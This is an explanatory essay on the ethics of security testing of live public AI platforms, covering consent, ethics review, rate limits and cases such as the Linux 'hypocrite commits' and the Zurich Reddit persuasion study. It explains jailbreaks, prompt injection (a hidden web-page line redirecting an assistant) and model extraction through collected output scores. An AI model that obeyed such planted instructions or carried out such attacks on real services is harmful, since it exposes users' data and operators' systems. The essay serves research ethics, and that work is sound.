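# The ethics of security research on live public AI platforms

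## What is a live AI platform, who can a test of it harm, and which ethical principles apply?

Computer security depends in part on outsiders who look for weaknesses in a company's products and report what they find. University groups, specialist firms and hobbyists now test chatbots and other products built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) in the same way. Many of the disputes in the literature on the ethics of this testing carry over from earlier research on networks, stolen passwords and malicious software. AI products add a practical difficulty because testers often cannot get a copy, and so run their tests on the same system that the public is using.

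A *live platform* is an AI product in public use that runs on its operator's servers. The *operator* is the company or person who runs the platform and can change it, limit it or close accounts on it. Examples of live platforms include a chatbot on an airline's website, a model that programmers reach through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), an app store inside a chatbot, and a site where AI agents exchange messages. *Third-party developers* build apps, bots or agents on top of many platforms. *Good-faith research* is testing that aims to find or fix flaws, is designed to avoid harm, and produces results used mainly to improve security or safety.

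### Live platforms, copies and sandboxes

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run their own copy of the model. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 40 published attack techniques against five downloaded models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and judged the outcome of 192,500 runs. The study excluded closed APIs, and its method required reading the models' internal activations, which open weights make possible. Nobody else was using those five copies, so no run could slow down a stranger's session, expose a customer's record or add to an operator's bill, as the same requests to a public chatbot could.

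A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. A tester can use one to build an imitation of a whole product, with invented customers and dummy tools, and let it fail. But the isolation is incomplete if the imitation sends prompts to a commercial model through an API, because that model is live.

Because such safe alternatives exist, testers need a reason to test a live platform. Often the reason is that the model is proprietary and its owner has never released the weights. But even a tester who had the weights would lack most of the product. Input and output filters, hidden instructions, permission checks, databases and connected tools all sit outside the model, and they provide much of the protection. Whether a customer-service bot leaks a record may depend entirely on which records the company's database lets it retrieve. Operators also swap in new models, rewrite instructions and tighten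 filters after release, so earlier results may no longer hold. Testers also can't assume that results from one model apply to another. Across the five models that Guo and colleagues tested, the success rate of the same 40 techniques ranged from 18.3% to 48.7% of valid attempts.

These reasons show that some questions need a live test, but not that a given tester's question does. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security, tells authors in its 2026 ethics guidelines to look for other methods, even if they are harder to carry out, and to scale down live experiments.

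### Kinds of flaw

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, an AI homework tutor instructed never to write a whole essay might write one when a pupil asks for a story in which a character reads her essay aloud. A *prompt injection* is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model follows that text instead of its user or operator. For example, a café owner might hide a line on the café's web page telling any AI model that reads the page to mention pineapples. An AI assistant would then mention pineapples to a customer who only asked for the opening hours.

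Two further kinds involve taking something out of the system. In *model extraction*, a person copies a model's behaviour by collecting its answers. For example, they might send a paid translation service many ordinary sentences and train a cheaper model on the translations. In *training-data extraction*, a person recovers text that the model memorised. If a model can reproduce a limerick that appeared only in one village newsletter, the newsletter was in its training data, and a private letter could surface in the same way. The last kind, *access-control failure*, is much older than AI. A customer might open her chat history and find a stranger's because the software around the model failed to check who was asking, even if the model itself worked correctly.

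The distinction between security and safety applies across these kinds. A *security flaw* lets someone reach data, functions or accounts they should not reach, such as the stranger's chat history. A *safety flaw* is a tendency of the AI system to produce harmful output or take harmful action, whether or not any access control fails. A hotel's chatbot has a safety flaw if a user can talk it into writing threats against the cleaning staff, even though nobody has broken into anything. Jailbreaks mostly expose safety flaws. Prompt injection can expose either kind. The pineapples are harmless, but a planted line that makes an assistant forward its user's mail can expose private data. Guo and colleagues therefore had to measure the two attacks differently. They counted a jailbreak as successful when the output broke a safety policy, and an injection when the model followed the planted instruction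 or used a tool without authorisation.

### Who a test can harm

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) lists several ways security research can cause harm: exposing sensitive information, disrupting services, breaking legal or ethical norms, or helping attackers by publishing tools and weaknesses. On a live platform, these harms affect different people.

The operator pays for the computing time, and its staff may spend a weekend investigating what looks like an attack. USENIX's guidelines mention both harms and add a third, the corruption of system state, as when a test leaves false records behind. Users may find the service slow or down, or may have their data exposed to the testers. A third-party developer who pays per request for the model behind a small app could be billed for a test of the operator's systems. A test might also harm bystanders who have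 no dealings with the platform, for example by exposing the passport number of a customer's travelling companion that the customer typed into a chat. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine a more drastic example, a research crawl of the internet that crashes insulin pump machines in hospitals.

Deceiving people is a harm even when nothing breaks. In the "hypocrite commits" affair, a group at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether the maintainers would accept them. The maintainers, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, objected, and the group withdrew its paper. A chatbot test can similarly deceive a human support agent who takes over the conversation.

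The testers also run risks. They may have to read disturbing output, lose accounts they need for other work, or face legal threats, and the most junior member of a group is usually the least able to refuse. USENIX therefore expects a team to show that it considered who holds power within the team when making its decision. Some harm occurs only after the test, when someone with worse intentions uses the published result.

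### The Menlo principles and the travel chatbot

When weighing such harms, security researchers usually start from the four principles in *The Menlo Report*, which Dittrich and Kenneally (2012) produced with a working group of academics, lawyers and officials. The US Department of Homeland Security released a first version in December 2011 and, after inviting comments for 60 days, an amended one in August 2012. Three of the principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American document on the ethics of medical and behavioural research. The working group added the fourth, respect for law and public interest.

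Dittrich and Kenneally argue for adapting Belmont because computer researchers are further removed from the people they could harm. Medical researchers meet their patients, whereas computer researchers study machines and often can't identify the people behind them. A mistake can also reach a great many of those people very fast. They conclude that reviewers should ask whether research could harm humans, not merely whether humans are its subjects.

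An invented case makes the principles easier to compare. A university team of three, one of them a doctoral student, wants to find out whether a public travel chatbot reveals other customers' bookings. The travel company runs the chatbot, which looks up reservations in the company's database. The company rents the underlying language model from another firm and does not know about the test.

*Respect for persons* means that people take part in research voluntarily and after informed consent, and that researchers also respect people whom the research affects but does not target. The customers whose bookings might appear have not consented, and the team cannot ask them because it will not know who they are until it sees their bookings. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable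 without the waiver, and, where appropriate, the subjects receive information afterwards. But the team could open two accounts of its own, make a booking in each, and check whether one account can see the other's booking. If that test answers the question, the research is practicable without involving strangers and does not qualify for a waiver.

*Beneficence* combines a duty not to harm with a duty to maximise probable benefits and minimise probable harms, after assessing both systematically. The benefit could be large, since a repair would protect every customer. The doctoral student's publication does not count towards it, because *The Menlo Report* weighs risks to individuals against benefits to society, not benefits to researchers. The possible harms are extra load on the platform, alarm among the company's staff and, most seriously, exposure of customers' itineraries. A burglar could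 use an itinerary to learn when a house will be empty, and a violent former partner could use one to find where someone will be sleeping. The two-account design removes most of the risk of exposure, but a faulty lookup may still return a stranger's booking when the team asks for its own. Dittrich and Kenneally advise researchers to prepare for such events in advance, including by listing the people to notify, so the team should know whom to call at the travel company before testing begins.

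Under *justice*, researchers must choose their subjects fairly, not for convenience, and spread the burdens and benefits of research equitably. The team would breach this principle if its question concerned large commercial chatbots but it tested a small charity's booking bot for refugees because it expected nobody there to notice. The timing of publication matters too. Criminals can sometimes exploit a published weakness before its owner can repair it, which leaves customers bearing the risk of a publication that earns the researchers credit. This is one argument for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first report a flaw privately, then publish after a fix or an agreed period.

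*Respect for law and public interest* requires legal due diligence, openness about methods and results, and accountability. The team would have to find out which privacy and computer-crime laws apply, read the company's terms of use, document its method and be ready to defend it in public. An ethics board's waiver does not remove these legal duties, because a statute may still require the system owner's permission. If the laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, Dittrich and Kenneally expect researchers to have an ethically defensible justification and to accept the consequences. So the principle does not rule out every test that an operator forbids. Some operators reduce the problem by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

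During the consultation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2012) objected to the whole approach. It urged the department to follow federal privacy laws such as the Privacy Act of 1974, and said the Menlo principles were non-binding, unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. EPIC was right about enforcement, and Dittrich and Kenneally themselves recommend no enforcement mechanism. But the Privacy Act governs how government agencies handle personal data, so it would do little for a private travel company's customers if a university team exposed their data. The report's official standing has since weakened. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), the department has archived it without offering a successor, although security conferences still recommend it.

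### Outcomes against duties

The four principles can conflict when applied to a single test, and they have no order of priority. Kohno and colleagues, two security researchers and a philosopher, trace many such conflicts to two older kinds of moral reasoning that both influenced the Menlo principles. *Consequentialist* reasoning judges an action by its results. The right choice is the one with the best balance of benefit over harm, counting everyone. *Duty-based* (or deontological) reasoning starts from what people owe one another. In the strict version that Kohno and colleagues adopt, an action that violates someone's right is wrong, however much it benefits others.

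To show the difference, Kohno and colleagues wrote scenarios modelled on the trolley problem, in which a driver can save five people by steering into one. Their Scenario B is close to the travel case. Thieves steal a job-matching company's records, including all applications, and post them online. The public suspects that the company's AI system discriminates, and a research group with a copy of the data could find out. Many of the applicants have asked for the data to be deleted everywhere. A consequentialist would study the data, because the harm from the theft has already happened and far more people stand to gain from a fairer system. On the duty-based view, the applicants keep their right to privacy after the theft, and using their files against their wishes treats them purely as a means. The researchers cannot write to ask for consent, because they would have to use the stolen data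 to find the addresses.

Consequentialist and duty-based reasoning can each favour either disclosure or silence, depending on the case. In Scenario A, researchers discover a weakness in an implanted medical device that nobody can repair and that, by stipulation, nobody will ever exploit. Publication would only frighten patients, some of whom might give up a device that adds ten years to their lives. A consequentialist would therefore keep silent, but a duty-based reasoner would publish because patients have a right to full information when they decide about their own bodies. In Scenario C, a conference reviewer who has promised confidentiality reads about a dangerous flaw in her own employer's product. Telling her employer would lead to a better outcome but violate her duty to keep the promise.

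Suppose the two-account test of the travel company's chatbot finds nothing, but the team suspects that the leak affects only bookings made before a change of database. The team could check by getting the chatbot to display ten real customers' old itineraries. Three researchers would glance at the itineraries and delete them, and the company could then close a hole that exposes a million people. On a simple count of outcomes, the team should go ahead. A duty-based reasoner would say that the ten customers have a right not to have strangers read their travel plans, and that the interests of the million do not cancel that right.

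How deep this disagreement goes depends on details that the invented scenarios leave out. Kohno and colleagues gave their decision-makers only two options and removed most of the uncertainty, and they stress that real cases are not like that. The travel team only suspects a leak, so the expected benefit falls as the chance that the team is wrong rises. A consequentialist may also judge by rules instead of single acts, and a rule that lets any team with a suspicion read ten strangers' itineraries looks much worse than one team doing it once. Most importantly, the team has a third option, which is to tell the company what it suspects and let the company check its own old bookings. The dispute between outcomes and duties is hard to avoid only when an operator refuses or does not answer, and no less intrusive method will work.

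In one variation on the insulin pump scenario, the researchers know that their crawl might crash machines, proceed because the findings will help their paper, and by luck crash nothing. A consequentialist who counts only actual outcomes would not object, but one who counts likely outcomes would, as would anyone who judges by intentions. Likely outcomes seem the better standard for live tests, if only because testers have to decide before the actual outcomes exist. Under USENIX's guidelines, it is unethical to foresee a bad outcome, proceed anyway, and then explain in the paper how others might avoid it.

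### Ethics boards and conference review

Universities have ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, and in the United States government-funded research on human subjects must pass one. The federal rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Under this definition, harm to a service, and through the service to its users, can fall outside the board's remit. If the team testing the travel chatbot plans to display strangers' bookings, it will obtain identifiable private information, and the board has a reason to examine the plan. If the team uses only its own two accounts, the board may find no human subject and send the application back, even though the same number of requests could overload the chatbot just as badly.

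The Linux affair shows this gap. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that conference reviewers told the researchers to consult their review board, which decided that an experiment on unsuspecting maintainers was not human-subjects research. Dittrich and Kenneally had warned in 2012 that boards without enough technical expertise might let risky computer research proceed. Hobbyists have no board to consult, and Kohno and colleagues note that many European institutions leave ethical decisions to the researchers.

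That leaves the conferences, where most academic security research appears. Their reviewers can reject papers, and researchers' careers depend on acceptance. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, documents how organisers have repeatedly changed the rules in recent years, using 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and 20 interviews with members of the field. When USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, many authors were unprepared, and the organisers rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

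USENIX kept the requirement for its 2026 conference and made it more specific. Authors had to list everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms and what they had done to reduce them, and separately justify doing the work and publishing it. The guidance on live systems covers services and APIs that give access to otherwise non-public models. Researchers should experiment on these without consent only after carefully analyzing the possible harm to the provider and its other users. Their paper must explain why the method was necessary and which risks remained, and they cannot rely on a similar earlier experiment as justification. Authors who broke a platform's terms of service should at least have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate. Approval from an ethics board does not replace any of these steps.

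The current rules are looser. In the call for its August 2027 conference, whose first submission deadline passed in August 2026, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines, but they expect established research approaches to need little ethical analysis and want authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks.

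The change has some merit, since several of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that heavier regulation would lead to mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section for them. But the new scheme is a poor fit for live tests of chatbots. Many teams have published such tests, so an author could call the approach established and write nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 guideline that precedent is no excuse. A wider weakness is that reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over, when rejecting it cannot make anyone's exposed itinerary private again. Some researchers have proposed registering studies in advance, or sharing review boards between institutions, so that the judgement happens earlier.

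### What authors write about their own ethics

Published papers give some evidence of how much ethical reasoning conference review prompts. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. They found that ethics reporting was uneven, and that authors who discussed ethics tended to mention board approval, human-subject protection and disclosure of flaws but seldom weighed harms against benefits. For a test of a live platform, weighing harms against benefits is the most important of these, because the test may involve no human subjects in the formal sense.

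*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covers a smaller group whose work is closer to AI, namely researchers who build language-model systems that break into computers. Happe and Cito started from survey articles, traced the references back to two early systems, and searched for later papers that cited either one. This gave them 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. They read the papers separately and noted recurring themes, then agreed on a common list of themes and went through every paper again with it.

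Papers on 13 of the 15 prototypes mentioned ethics, but only one mentioned an ethics board. The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who will use such systems, while 20% argued that their prototype was not yet good enough to be dangerous. Ten teams released their code, citing reproducibility and the custom among security professionals of sharing general-purpose tools. Teams that withheld their code feared misuse.

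The high figure of 13 calls for some caution because it counts any mention of dual use, however brief. One paper discussed it in a single sentence. Happe and Cito also found authors contradicting themselves. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine, but wrote in the ethics section that the system's few capabilities limited the harm it could do. Happe and Cito are not neutral, since they wrote three of the 16 papers and say they lean towards releasing tools.

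Their most useful observation for live testing is that sandboxes typically protect the researchers' own machines and not necessarily anyone else. All the prototypes ran in some form of isolated environment, and 53% of the papers described it as a protection. At least one team, Richard Fang and colleagues, also tested outside a sandbox. They tried their system on 50 selected websites, found a single flaw, and could not reach the creator of the affected site to report it. Happe and Cito ask how the team had obtained approval to test that site. The need to prepare defenders may be a good reason to build such a system, but it does not show that the team had permission to test the site.

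## Whose consent does a tester need?

A test of a live platform can affect the operator, its users, third-party developers and bystanders, and each can consent only on their own behalf. The travel company in the earlier example can agree to extra traffic on its chatbot and false alarms for its staff, but it cannot consent for a customer whose itinerary three university researchers might read, or for the firm that supplies its language model. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, also states that a company cannot authorise tests of systems that belong to a third party.

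A user's consent has limits too. A customer can let the researchers into her account to read her own bookings, but the account may also hold her companion's passport number, which is not hers to share. Her permission also doesn't oblige the travel company to allow the testing.

When an app on the platform comes from a third-party developer, a tester may need consent from both the developer and the platform's operator. The developer of a recipe app inside a chatbot may invite testers to attack it, but the testers' requests will also pass through the operator's model. If only the operator permits the test, the app's data may still be on the developer's server, which the operator doesn't control.

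Bystanders are the hardest to ask for consent, since they often don't know the platform exists. So a tester usually has to design the test so that it never affects them.

### Permission from the operator

An operator can consent explicitly either by giving permission to a tester who asks or by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what anyone may test and where to report the results. A published policy saves testers from waiting for a reply, but it covers only the tests its author thought to include. Testers who have neither kind of permission sometimes presume consent because the service is open to the public.

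For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues relied on individual permission. They wanted to know how much of a closed model an outsider could reconstruct from its answers. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Companies often keep the length of that list secret because it gives a clue to the model's size. An outsider who collects enough scores can work out the list's length and then most of the layer's content.

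The team asked OpenAI for approval before extracting anything. It chose five OpenAI models because no other production models came with advance permission. It recovered the length of the list for all five, for $1 to $800 each, and OpenAI confirmed that the lengths were correct. It extracted the whole layer from two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. To keep the weights of the other three secure, it did not extract their full layers and only estimated the price, which was $8,000 for the most expensive model.

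Carlini and colleagues then deleted all the data from the attack. They published the lengths for three models that OpenAI had since retired and, at OpenAI's request, withheld those for the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several that were not. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

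Permission let the researchers check the secret numbers with OpenAI, the only party able to confirm them, and in return OpenAI had a say in what they published. An uninvited tester would have had no such confirmation. The team was also unusually well placed to ask for permission, since nine of its fourteen members worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. A student who writes to a support address can't count on the same answer.

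The models are long out of date, and USENIX's 2026 guidelines on live systems show that publishing such work still does not generally require asking for consent before testing.

### Consent presumed from a public service

The case for presuming consent comes from researchers who scan large numbers of websites. *PrivacyScore* (2017), which describes a tool that rates the privacy and security of websites, defends scanning without permission on the ground that people put up public websites to have visitors. A scan typically transfers less than a megabyte, and the public benefit of the ratings outweighs that burden. The argument is stronger because criminals already probe public services without asking, so requiring permission holds back only the people who would have reported what they found.

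One objection is that testers can't be sure their tests are harmless. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) reports a scan of mail servers across the internet. The researchers rehearsed it on devices with little computing power, spread the connections over time and published an address for complaints. While investigating one complaint, they found a bug that crashed part of Dovecot, a mail-server program. Although they had taken more care than most, they could not foresee how other people's software would behave.

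Also, an operator that opens its AI platform to the public has not thereby consented to security tests, just as a shop that lets customers in has not invited them to try the lock on the stockroom. Many AI operators say in their terms what users may not do, and a tester can't presume consent to something the operator has expressly refused. A tester who goes ahead anyway needs some other justification.

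Scanning teams often try to make up for the missing consent. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) calls large-scale vulnerability scanning a legal and ethical grey area. Its scanner identified itself to each website and offered a way to opt out, and the team limited what it downloaded and discarded the data after the study. Operators can opt out only if they notice the scan. After the mail-server study, the researchers received 16 e-mails asking them to leave the sender's machines out of future scans.

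Presuming consent is riskier when the operator is one person. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* criticises a study that sent e-mails about privacy law and described the recipients as "websites", as if nobody ran them. A volunteer who runs a small social media site may lose sleep wondering whether ignoring such a message will lead to a lawsuit. Many bots and apps on AI platforms also have a single developer, who may react the same way to what looks like an attack.

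### What website operators accept

In *Where Are the Red Lines?*, Hantke, Roth and colleagues (2024) studied views on automated tests that check large numbers of websites for server weaknesses. They conducted 23 interviews with legal experts on German law, website operators, and members of the ethics committees of two leading security conferences. They then surveyed 119 operators. Of these, 36.1% were comfortable with academics running such tests on their servers, 21.8% were somewhat comfortable, and about a third were uncomfortable to some degree.

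The answers varied with the test. The table shows the share of surveyed operators who were at least somewhat comfortable or uncomfortable with each of five scenarios. The rest were neutral or did not answer.

| What the tester does | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the database pause briefly, which reveals a weakness without reading any data | 69.7% | 22.7% |
| Looks for private files that the site exposes by mistake | 67.2% | 21.8% |
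| Requests another user's information by changing an ID number | 66.4% | 22.7% |
| Sends an invalid request that accidentally crashes a server | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| Stores code on the site that runs in visitors' browsers and reports back | 39.5% | 49.6% |

The share of people comfortable with the test fell from 66.4% to 27.7% when the tester altered another user's data instead of only reading it. In the interviews, operators objected most to deliberate disruption and to leaks or manipulation of users' private information. Most could forgive one accidental crash if the researchers then stopped.

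An operator's consent can't replace a user's, as the third row of the table shows. Two-thirds of the operators were comfortable with a test that could show a researcher other people's information, but Hantke and colleagues did not survey those people. The legal experts raised privacy law, and members of the ethics committees asked why the tester hadn't created two accounts and tried to access one from the other.

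The percentages probably overstate how welcome testers are. Hantke and colleagues sent 200,000 e-mails and got 119 answers, and they suspect that operators who care about security were more likely to reply. The survey also dates from 2023 and covers ordinary websites. Chatbot operators, who pay for computing time each time the chatbot responds, may be less tolerant.

Almost all the operators interviewed said they would prefer researchers to ask for consent or at least announce a scan in advance. Hantke and colleagues consider this impractical. Of their 200,000 e-mails, 159,009 bounced, and a study limited to operators who consent would mostly measure the careful ones. As a partial substitute, they propose an independent board that would approve studies in advance and publish a list of current scans with contact details. Surveyed operators grew more comfortable with scanning under such a scheme,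 although approval would come from the board rather than from them.

The argument that getting consent is impractical is convincing for a scan of a million websites. It is much weaker for a test of one chatbot, whose operator is easy to identify and often publishes a security contact. It is somewhat stronger when researchers want to examine thousands of small apps in a chatbot's app store, because many of the developers may never reply.

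### The "hypocrite commits"

The University of Minnesota researchers who sent flawed code to the Linux maintainers could have asked for consent but decided not to. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted their paper, later investigated. It reported that the group sent the maintainers five patches (proposed changes to the code) from two anonymous Gmail addresses (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three contained deliberate bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of these, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs. One patch was valid and went into the kernel, and the group had sent another by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches in the study, one of them valid, and says that none got past review.

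Wu and Lu (2020) defended the study in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* as an attempt to make the patching process more secure. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021), Lu, Wu and Pakki conceded that they should have found a way to consult the community and obtain permission. They had not asked because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for bad patches. They promised to consult community leaders about future projects.

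The university's ethics board became involved too late. Four reviewers had placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and only one of them mentioned ethics, briefly. The programme chairs sent the authors to the board only after people had complained about the abstract on Twitter, when the experiment was already over. The board ruled that the study did not involve human subjects. In 2021 IEEE S&P reviewed the documents behind that ruling and found that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment. It also said that it had been wrong to request the board's review so late, because a board should decide before a study begins.

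The conference's committee never settled whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it concluded that either way, the study had violated people's autonomy under *The Menlo Report*'s standards. It also believed that an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as valuable scientifically and much less likely to do harm. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

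The study also harmed people who had no part in it. In April 2021 other researchers from the same university sent poor-quality patches in good faith for a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took them for another experiment and banned the university from contributing. Maintainers then rechecked the university's earlier contributions. The official report thanked 85 developers for this work, according to a reader's comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. Machek (2021), replying to the report on the kernel's mailing list, pointed out that nobody at the university had deceived the maintainers in 2021 and asked whether the maintainers now owed the university an apology. The community had spent far more time dealing with the effects of three bad patches than reviewing them, and honest contributors had lost its trust.

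### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's experiment tested how AI-written arguments affect people who don't know that an AI wrote them, rather than looking for security flaws. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators disclosed that researchers had been secretly posting AI-generated comments there. The researchers posted about 1,700 comments over four months, according to news reports. Some of the accounts purportedly belonged to a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts.

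The researchers did not have consent from the people they were trying to persuade or from the moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read each comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the rules but considered the subject important enough to justify it.

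In this case, an ethics committee saw the plan beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and comply with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators went public, the university gave the study's leader a formal warning, the committee announced a stricter review process, and the researchers decided not to publish. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the persuasive tactics in the comments, lists the original study's authors as never publicly identified.

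The Minnesota board ruled after the experiment and on incomplete information. The Zurich committee gave sensible advice in time but could not enforce it. Earlier ethics review, which several researchers have proposed, would therefore have helped in Minnesota but made little difference in Zurich.

### When deception is defensible

Both groups argued that honesty would have ruined the result. That is sometimes true, but it doesn't mean people must be left unaware of the whole experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments on much the same question as the Zurich study. All participants gave informed consent to a conversation, and the researchers concealed only whether they were talking to a human or an AI. An ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work.

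The Zurich researchers could reply that volunteers in a study may not behave like people on their own forum, and that only a field experiment shows what covert AI persuasion does in practice. This is a fair point about the evidence, but a much less convincing reason to let an account pose as a rape victim, because the study could have measured persuasion without that lie.

Deception is easiest to defend if the truth would spoil the result and no honest method would work, if the likely harm is small, and if an independent board has approved a complete description of the study in advance. It also helps if someone entitled to speak for the deceived knows about the plan. One reader in the LWN discussion compared the Linux study to the fake phishing e-mails that companies send their own staff. Another replied that a senior person approves those e-mails and that employees have usually accepted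 terms that allow them. The Minnesota group could have confidentially approached a few senior maintainers, who could then have stopped any bad patch before it did damage.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) similarly observes that in red teaming, where security staff play attackers, the attacker and the target often belong to the same organisation, or the attacker acts on the target's behalf. The organisation has therefore agreed to the deception. An outsider testing a chatbot has no such agreement. Telling the chatbot an invented story deceives no person as long as only the software reads it. If a human support agent takes over, the tester should end the test and explain.

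People need to learn afterwards what was false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them, and gave them the correct answers to the quiz questions whose answers were already known. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes riskier experiments, in which some participants talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to the false claims went through a structured correction before leaving. Where the design allows it, a debriefing should also let people withdraw their data.

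All of this depends on knowing who the participants are. The maintainers were at least identifiable, and IEEE S&P criticised the Minnesota group for not debriefing them. On Reddit, anyone could have read the comments without replying. The moderators' announcement reached some of those readers, but nobody can tell how many others still believe they read a trauma counsellor's advice. A tester who deceives an open audience can't promise to debrief it, which is a strong reason not to deceive one.

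### Testing only one's own accounts

Testers can avoid most of these problems by attacking only accounts they control, as in the two-account test of the travel chatbot. Where the platform allows it, they can also build their own app or agent and fill it with invented data, as a study of apps inside ChatGPT did. These tests don't target other users' or developers' data, so the main consent still in question is the operator's.

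In the red-lines study, all the ethics committee members were satisfied with the ID-number test when the tester used only dummy profiles. This change made another 12.6% of the surveyed operators comfortable with the test, bringing the total to 79%, but 14.3% still objected. One legal expert noted that dummy accounts might breach a site's terms even if they broke no criminal law. Some operators wanted the accounts to be recognisably linked, for example by similar names.

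The design limits what a tester can learn. It can show that a flaw exists, but not how many real customers it affects or how many other developers have made the same mistake. It can miss a leak that affects only old records, as the travel team suspected, or only accounts with years of data. A team that builds its own deliberately careless app learns what the platform permits, but not how careless real developers are. Invented profiles cannot show how real people would respond to a manipulative bot.

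On platforms where AI agents read one another's posts, even a test between a tester's own accounts may reach other people's agents. If a team posts a harmless prompt injection intended for its own second agent, a stranger's agent might read it first and follow it. Hantke and colleagues asked site operators about a similar case, in which test code on a site runs in visitors' browsers. They then asked the operators who were not comfortable with this about a milder version, in which only the tester's own accounts would report back. This version satisfied another 21% of all the operators surveyed, but 33.6% remained uncomfortable, since other visitors' browsers would still run the code. If the platform offers private channels, the team can avoid the problem by using one that only its own agents can enter. Otherwise it needs the operator's help to keep other agents away, or an isolated copy of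 the platform.

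## How many queries may a tester send?

A tester who attacks only their own accounts still uses the operator's computers and may run up someone's bill. The number of queries matters more for AI products than for ordinary websites, because each answer takes a lot of computing and testers often want to send hundreds or thousands of queries. They want that many because a chatbot can answer the same question well one minute and badly the next, so one good answer proves little.

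### How rate limits work

Operators control traffic with *rate limits*, which cap how many requests or how much text an account may send in a given time. They measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute caps for each model on requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI's *Rate limits* includes daily caps as well. Whichever cap a customer reaches first limits them, so a customer allowed 20 requests a minute can use them up on 20 tiny questions without coming near the token cap.

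A customer can't always use a minute's allowance all at once. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a script that sends a burst at the start of each minute can get errors. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how quickly traffic may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

Some operators cap *concurrency*, the number of requests in progress at once. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* allows each account 500 simultaneous requests to one model and 2,500 to another, and a request counts toward the cap until its answer is complete. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a cap of 500 allows 25 new requests a second, or 1,500 a minute.

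The operator must also decide whose requests to add together. DeepSeek counts by account, whichever access key the customer uses. Anthropic counts by organisation, and OpenAI by organisation and by project. A website that lets people chat without logging in may count by network address, because it has no accounts to count by. A whole university can share one address, so a test could lock out the tester's colleagues.

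Operators set usage limits mainly to keep the service available, control costs and catch abuse. OpenAI explains that one customer's excessive requests could slow the service for everyone else, and that a malicious customer could flood it with requests. Anthropic says limits also reduce accidental overspending. It may give new customers lower limits until they have built up a history, to guard against fraud.

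### Harm below the limit

A tester cannot tell from any of these caps how much traffic is harmless. Suppose a volunteer runs a bot that answers questions about rural buses. It uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. If a typical question takes 1,000 input tokens, including the bot's instructions, and 500 output tokens, it costs the volunteer $0.007. She has set a spending limit of $20 a month.

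A tester now sends the bot one question every ten seconds. That is six requests a minute, far below 4,000, the lowest standard limit Anthropic lists for this model. But after 2,857 questions, or just under eight hours, the tester has used up the volunteer's $20 spending limit. Anthropic then rejects the bot's requests until the limit resets or the volunteer raises it, and passengers get no answers. Even without a spending limit, the tester's questions would have used up part of the allowance her passengers share.

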